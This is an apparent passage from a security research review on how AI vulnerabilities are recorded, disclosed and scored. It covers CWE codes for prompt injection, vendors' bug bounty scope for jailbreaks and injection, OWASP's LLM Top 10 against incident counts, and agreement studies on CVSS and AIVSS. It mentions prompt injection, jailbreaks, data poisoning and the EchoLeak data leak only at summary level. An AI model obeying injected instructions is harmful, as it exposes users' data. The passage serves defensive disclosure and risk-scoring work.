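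The study found no distinct weakness specific to language models. This is the best evidence so far for MITRE's view that many reports of AI vulnerabilities involve ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding software. But the study looked at open-source packages, which consist mainly of such software, and an advisory for a package would rarely cover a hosted model or a set of weights. The study was therefore likely to find ordinary weaknesses.

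Some prompt injections may also be recorded under other codes. MITRE earlier advised using CWE-77 for most prompt injection cases, so some of the 22 command injections may have started with a prompt. Counting only records with CWE-1427 would miss any such cases, as well as the Mattermost vulnerability described earlier, which has CWE-1426. Until analysts use the codes more consistently, a low count for CWE-1427 will be weak evidence that prompt injection is rare.

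### What AI vendors agree to receive

Many AI vulnerabilities never reach a database because the vendor has no way to receive a report or doesn't want one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that the research firm Gartner lists as selling AI products. They looked for a reporting channel on the companies' websites, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found none for 96 companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

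Those 48 policies mention particular types of AI vulnerability 140 times. For each type, Piao and colleagues counted how often a policy declared it in scope and how often out of scope, and divided the first number by the total. Some of the results are:

| Type | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
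| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection means that ten of the fourteen companies whose policies mention it accept reports of it. It is not the share of all AI vendors, or of those whose policies mention AI, that accept such reports. The ten are only about 4% of the 264 companies. The percentages also change a lot when a single company changes its policy. If two of the ten had excluded prompt injection, the share would have been 57%.

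Companies whose policies don't mention AI may still accept reports of AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy, but it has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. Another 49 companies whose policies don't mention AI use bug bounty platforms that have added their own submission categories for it. Researchers can't know in advance whether these companies will consider a report.

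Piao and colleagues found that vendors were most willing to accept vulnerabilities described by the security property at stake, such as unauthorised access to data. Of 32 such mentions, 29 were in scope. This fits the argument that a data leak is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt, and so supports the existing schemes. But the wording may not be the reason. Exposing another customer's data does a different kind of harm from inventing a fact, and vendors would probably treat the two differently however a researcher described them.

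Vendors' reasons for excluding AI vulnerabilities are more informative than the percentages. Eight vendors said that the excluded problems had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that the results weren't reproducible, four accepted the risk as low, and two said that they couldn't patch the problem. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because fully preventing them may be "completely infeasible".

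Better records could address some of these objections. A measured success rate would deal with the complaint about reproducibility, and a status of "not fixable in this component" would let a vendor accept a report without promising a patch. But adding fields won't persuade a company that a jailbreak in a user's own session is a security problem. This disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability is the main reason some researchers want separate records for AI flaws.

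The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved the vendors in its sample. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of the incidents, general failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Vendors exclude many of these problems from their disclosure programmes, which supports keeping separate flaw records. However, the database's news sources are much more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a stolen model.

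Of 33 bug bounty programmes with public prices, 20 used the same severity levels and rewards for AI vulnerabilities as for other software. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Most of these vendors evidently think their existing severity levels work well enough to decide payments. Setting payments is a less demanding use of severity levels than public scoring, because the vendor knows its own product and nobody else has to reproduce the rating.

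A vendor's bug bounty policy is also separate from its CVE policy. A vendor might pay for a prompt injection report and fix its service without ever publishing a record, or publish a record for a vulnerability it would not pay for. These policies change quickly. More than fifteen vendors changed their rules on AI between January and August 2025, when the study ended, and OpenAI published its policy on CVE identifiers that November.

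### Where votes and incidents disagree

OWASP (2026) published the third edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. It ranks ten types of risk in products built on language models. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, to find out whether the risks that specialists worry about are the ones that cause incidents. Steve Wilson, who leads the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them (about six in seven) had enough detail to sort.

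The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the two agreed and where they didn't:

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incidents | Final rank (2025 rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 (1) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | In full agreement with the vote | 2 (2) |
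| Excessive agency | High | In close agreement with the vote | 3 (6) |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 (9) |

OWASP presumably combined some kind of points rather than averaging ranks, and prompt injection must have been well ahead in the vote to stay first. A weighted average of the ranks would have given prompt injection 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), and a risk that came second in both lists would have beaten it with a score of 2.

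OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to companies' hard work to prevent prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's conclusion that "the public count understates the risk". Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working. Invicti may be right, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers rarely used prompt injection or if nobody noticed when they did. Nasr and colleagues also tuned attacks to beat published defences, which is a reason to doubt that defences stop every capable attacker.

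Under-reporting could explain the gap only if it affects prompt injection more than other risks. If every type of incident were equally likely to reach a database, missing incidents would not change the ranking. There is good reason to expect a difference, since prompt injection is hard to detect and providers can fix it on their own servers without publishing a CVE record. But some of the same obstacles apply to reporting data leaks from hosted assistants, which still rank high in the incident data.

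The way OWASP sorted the incidents may matter just as much. Attackers usually use prompt injection to achieve something else. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection and ended with the disclosure of confidential data, and the assistant's broad access to company files made it worse, so a classifier could reasonably file it under any of the top three risks. If each incident could have only one category and the classifiers tended to choose the outcome, prompt injection would look rare even if it had started many of the incidents. Separate fields for cause, technique and impact would avoid this by recording all three for each incident.

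Companies that run AI agents could provide better evidence by publishing how many injected instructions they detect, how many they block and how many cause harm. Those counts would help distinguish a risk that defences usually stop from one that rarely occurs. For now, OWASP's decision to keep ranking prompt injection first is mainly a judgement by practitioners, and experience with attacks on real products may well justify it.

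The result for misinformation supports separate flaw records, because a wrong answer can cause serious harm when an agent acts on it, usually without any attacker involved. But misinformation's rank depends on which databases OWASP combined. CVE contains almost no records of misinformation, while a database of AI harms contains many, so adding more records from the harms database would raise misinformation's rank even if the actual risk had not changed.

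Excessive agency, which means giving an AI agent too much power, ranks high both among practitioners and in incident data. Of the list's results, this one best supports AIVSS, OWASP's own scoring system, because it is good evidence that a record should describe what an agent can do. It doesn't show that the AIVSS formula weights each capability correctly, since the list ranks types of risk and doesn't score individual vulnerabilities.

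### How far people agree on ordinary software

Like CitrixBleed 2 and EchoLeak, CVE-2023-29578 received two different scores. NVD scored it 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored it 5.5, according to *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026). These examples show that large disagreements happen, but not how often.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. Of these, 85% said CVSS was inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured error rates. The study linked inconsistent scoring more to features of CVSS, such as problematic metrics, than to evaluators' experience or knowledge of the documentation. If so, clearer definitions should help more than extra training. This supports small additions to the existing scheme, such as official scoring examples for AI agents.

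The survey also found that an assessment takes about five minutes on average. That leaves an analyst little time to trace which other systems an agent can reach, and AIVSS would require ten more values to be set.

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on CVE records from 2022 and 2023. They then used it to predict NVD's eight CVSS 3.1 metric values for 36,325 records from 2024, based only on the written descriptions. The model got all eight values right for 48.8% of the records and exactly one wrong for another 25.5%. It predicted the right severity band 69.9% of the time and the right CWE code 70.9% of the time.

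An error may come from the model, from a description that left something out, or from a debatable choice by NVD's analyst. Dixit and colleagues point out that analysts disagree and that NVD sometimes revises its values. A larger model would probably do better, so the differences between metrics matter more here than the overall accuracy. The model was least accurate on privileges required, at 78.8%, followed by the three impact metrics. It got attack vector, attack complexity and user interaction right more than 90% of the time, which the researchers attribute to descriptions almost always stating them.

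AI agents differ most from ordinary software in user interaction. This value was easy to predict in the study, but it was one of the hardest to settle for EchoLeak and the agent that reads a hostile web page. Scorers are therefore likely to agree less about AI agents than about conventional vulnerabilities, because the user's actions aren't yet described in CVSS terms.

Automated scores will matter more now that NIST no longer analyses every CVE record. Before researchers trained it, one model gave scores that matched its own CVSS values in only 3.4% of a sample of 2,000 records. When software calculated the score from those values, the share of records with the right severity band rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can inflate severity when people ask for a number directly, and said they may do better when they rate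 each metric against its definition. Another speaker, Obinna Okeke, reported that models may identify the right family of weakness but assign the wrong CWE code within it. This is a particular risk for AI vulnerabilities because MITRE's guidance is inconsistent.

Some apparent disagreement comes from the schemes rather than the people using them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared the results of CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's Exploitability Index for the same vulnerabilities. It used Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.01 for CVSS paired with each of the others. The schemes measure different things, so there is no reason for their results to match. The finding is a good argument against merging severity, likelihood and urgency into one number, including in any new score for AI.

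### Agreement on AI cases

The most direct test of AIVSS comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules for payments by AI agents. One person first scored a list of threats to the protocol. Eight others, from universities and industry, then chose the eleven CVSS 4.0 base values and the ten agent factors for each threat. They practised on two examples that didn't count towards the results. They never saw or chose a final score, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from the eight scorers' answers.

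Any two people's answers led to the same band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). The first person's band matched in 111 of 120 ratings. These results are encouraging for people who want to extend CVSS, and better than the disagreements over EchoLeak would suggest.

But analysts can agree on the severity band more easily with AIVSS than with CVSS, because the AIVSS formula puts most scores for capable agents near the top of the scale. Suppose two analysts give an agent a factor sum of 8 and use the default multiplier, with no mitigation. One calculates a CVSS score of 5.6 (Medium) and the other 9.3 (Critical). Their AIVSS scores are 9.0 and 9.8, so both rate the vulnerability Critical even though they disagree about almost everything that CVSS measures.

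Raters also agree more often by chance when one band dominates. If two people independently rated 90% of threats Critical and the rest High, without looking at the threats, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The 92.3% figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, although the study also used measures that are. A more useful test of AIVSS would report agreement on each of the 21 values and include some agents with few capabilities, since those are the cases where the bands could differ.

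The raters also had advantages that analysts often lack, because they all worked on one protocol with the same instructions. An analyst with a two-paragraph CVE description of a commercial assistant would have to guess how much the assistant remembers and which tools it can use. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scores are right, since people can consistently apply a formula that ranks vulnerabilities in the wrong order.

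The mitigation factor may be harder to agree on. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls in AI software projects from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Kappa, weighted in proportion to the size of each disagreement, was 0.58. The test was small and used a different scale from AIVSS's, but the task is similar because AIVSS analysts also judge whether protections are weak, partial or strong.

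In AIVSS, a difference of one level in the protection rating is enough to change the severity band. A vulnerability that scores 9.4 (Critical) with weak protections scores 7.8 (High) with partial ones and 6.3 (Medium) with strong ones. The two assessors disagreed mostly when a project's documentation described a control but they had nothing to inspect, such as an automated check that blocks unsafe code, to confirm it. A record that claims a mitigation should therefore link to evidence that the protection is switched on. The assessors' rule was to use the lower protection rating in unclear cases, and suppliers could reasonably do the same when they have only a written policy to show.
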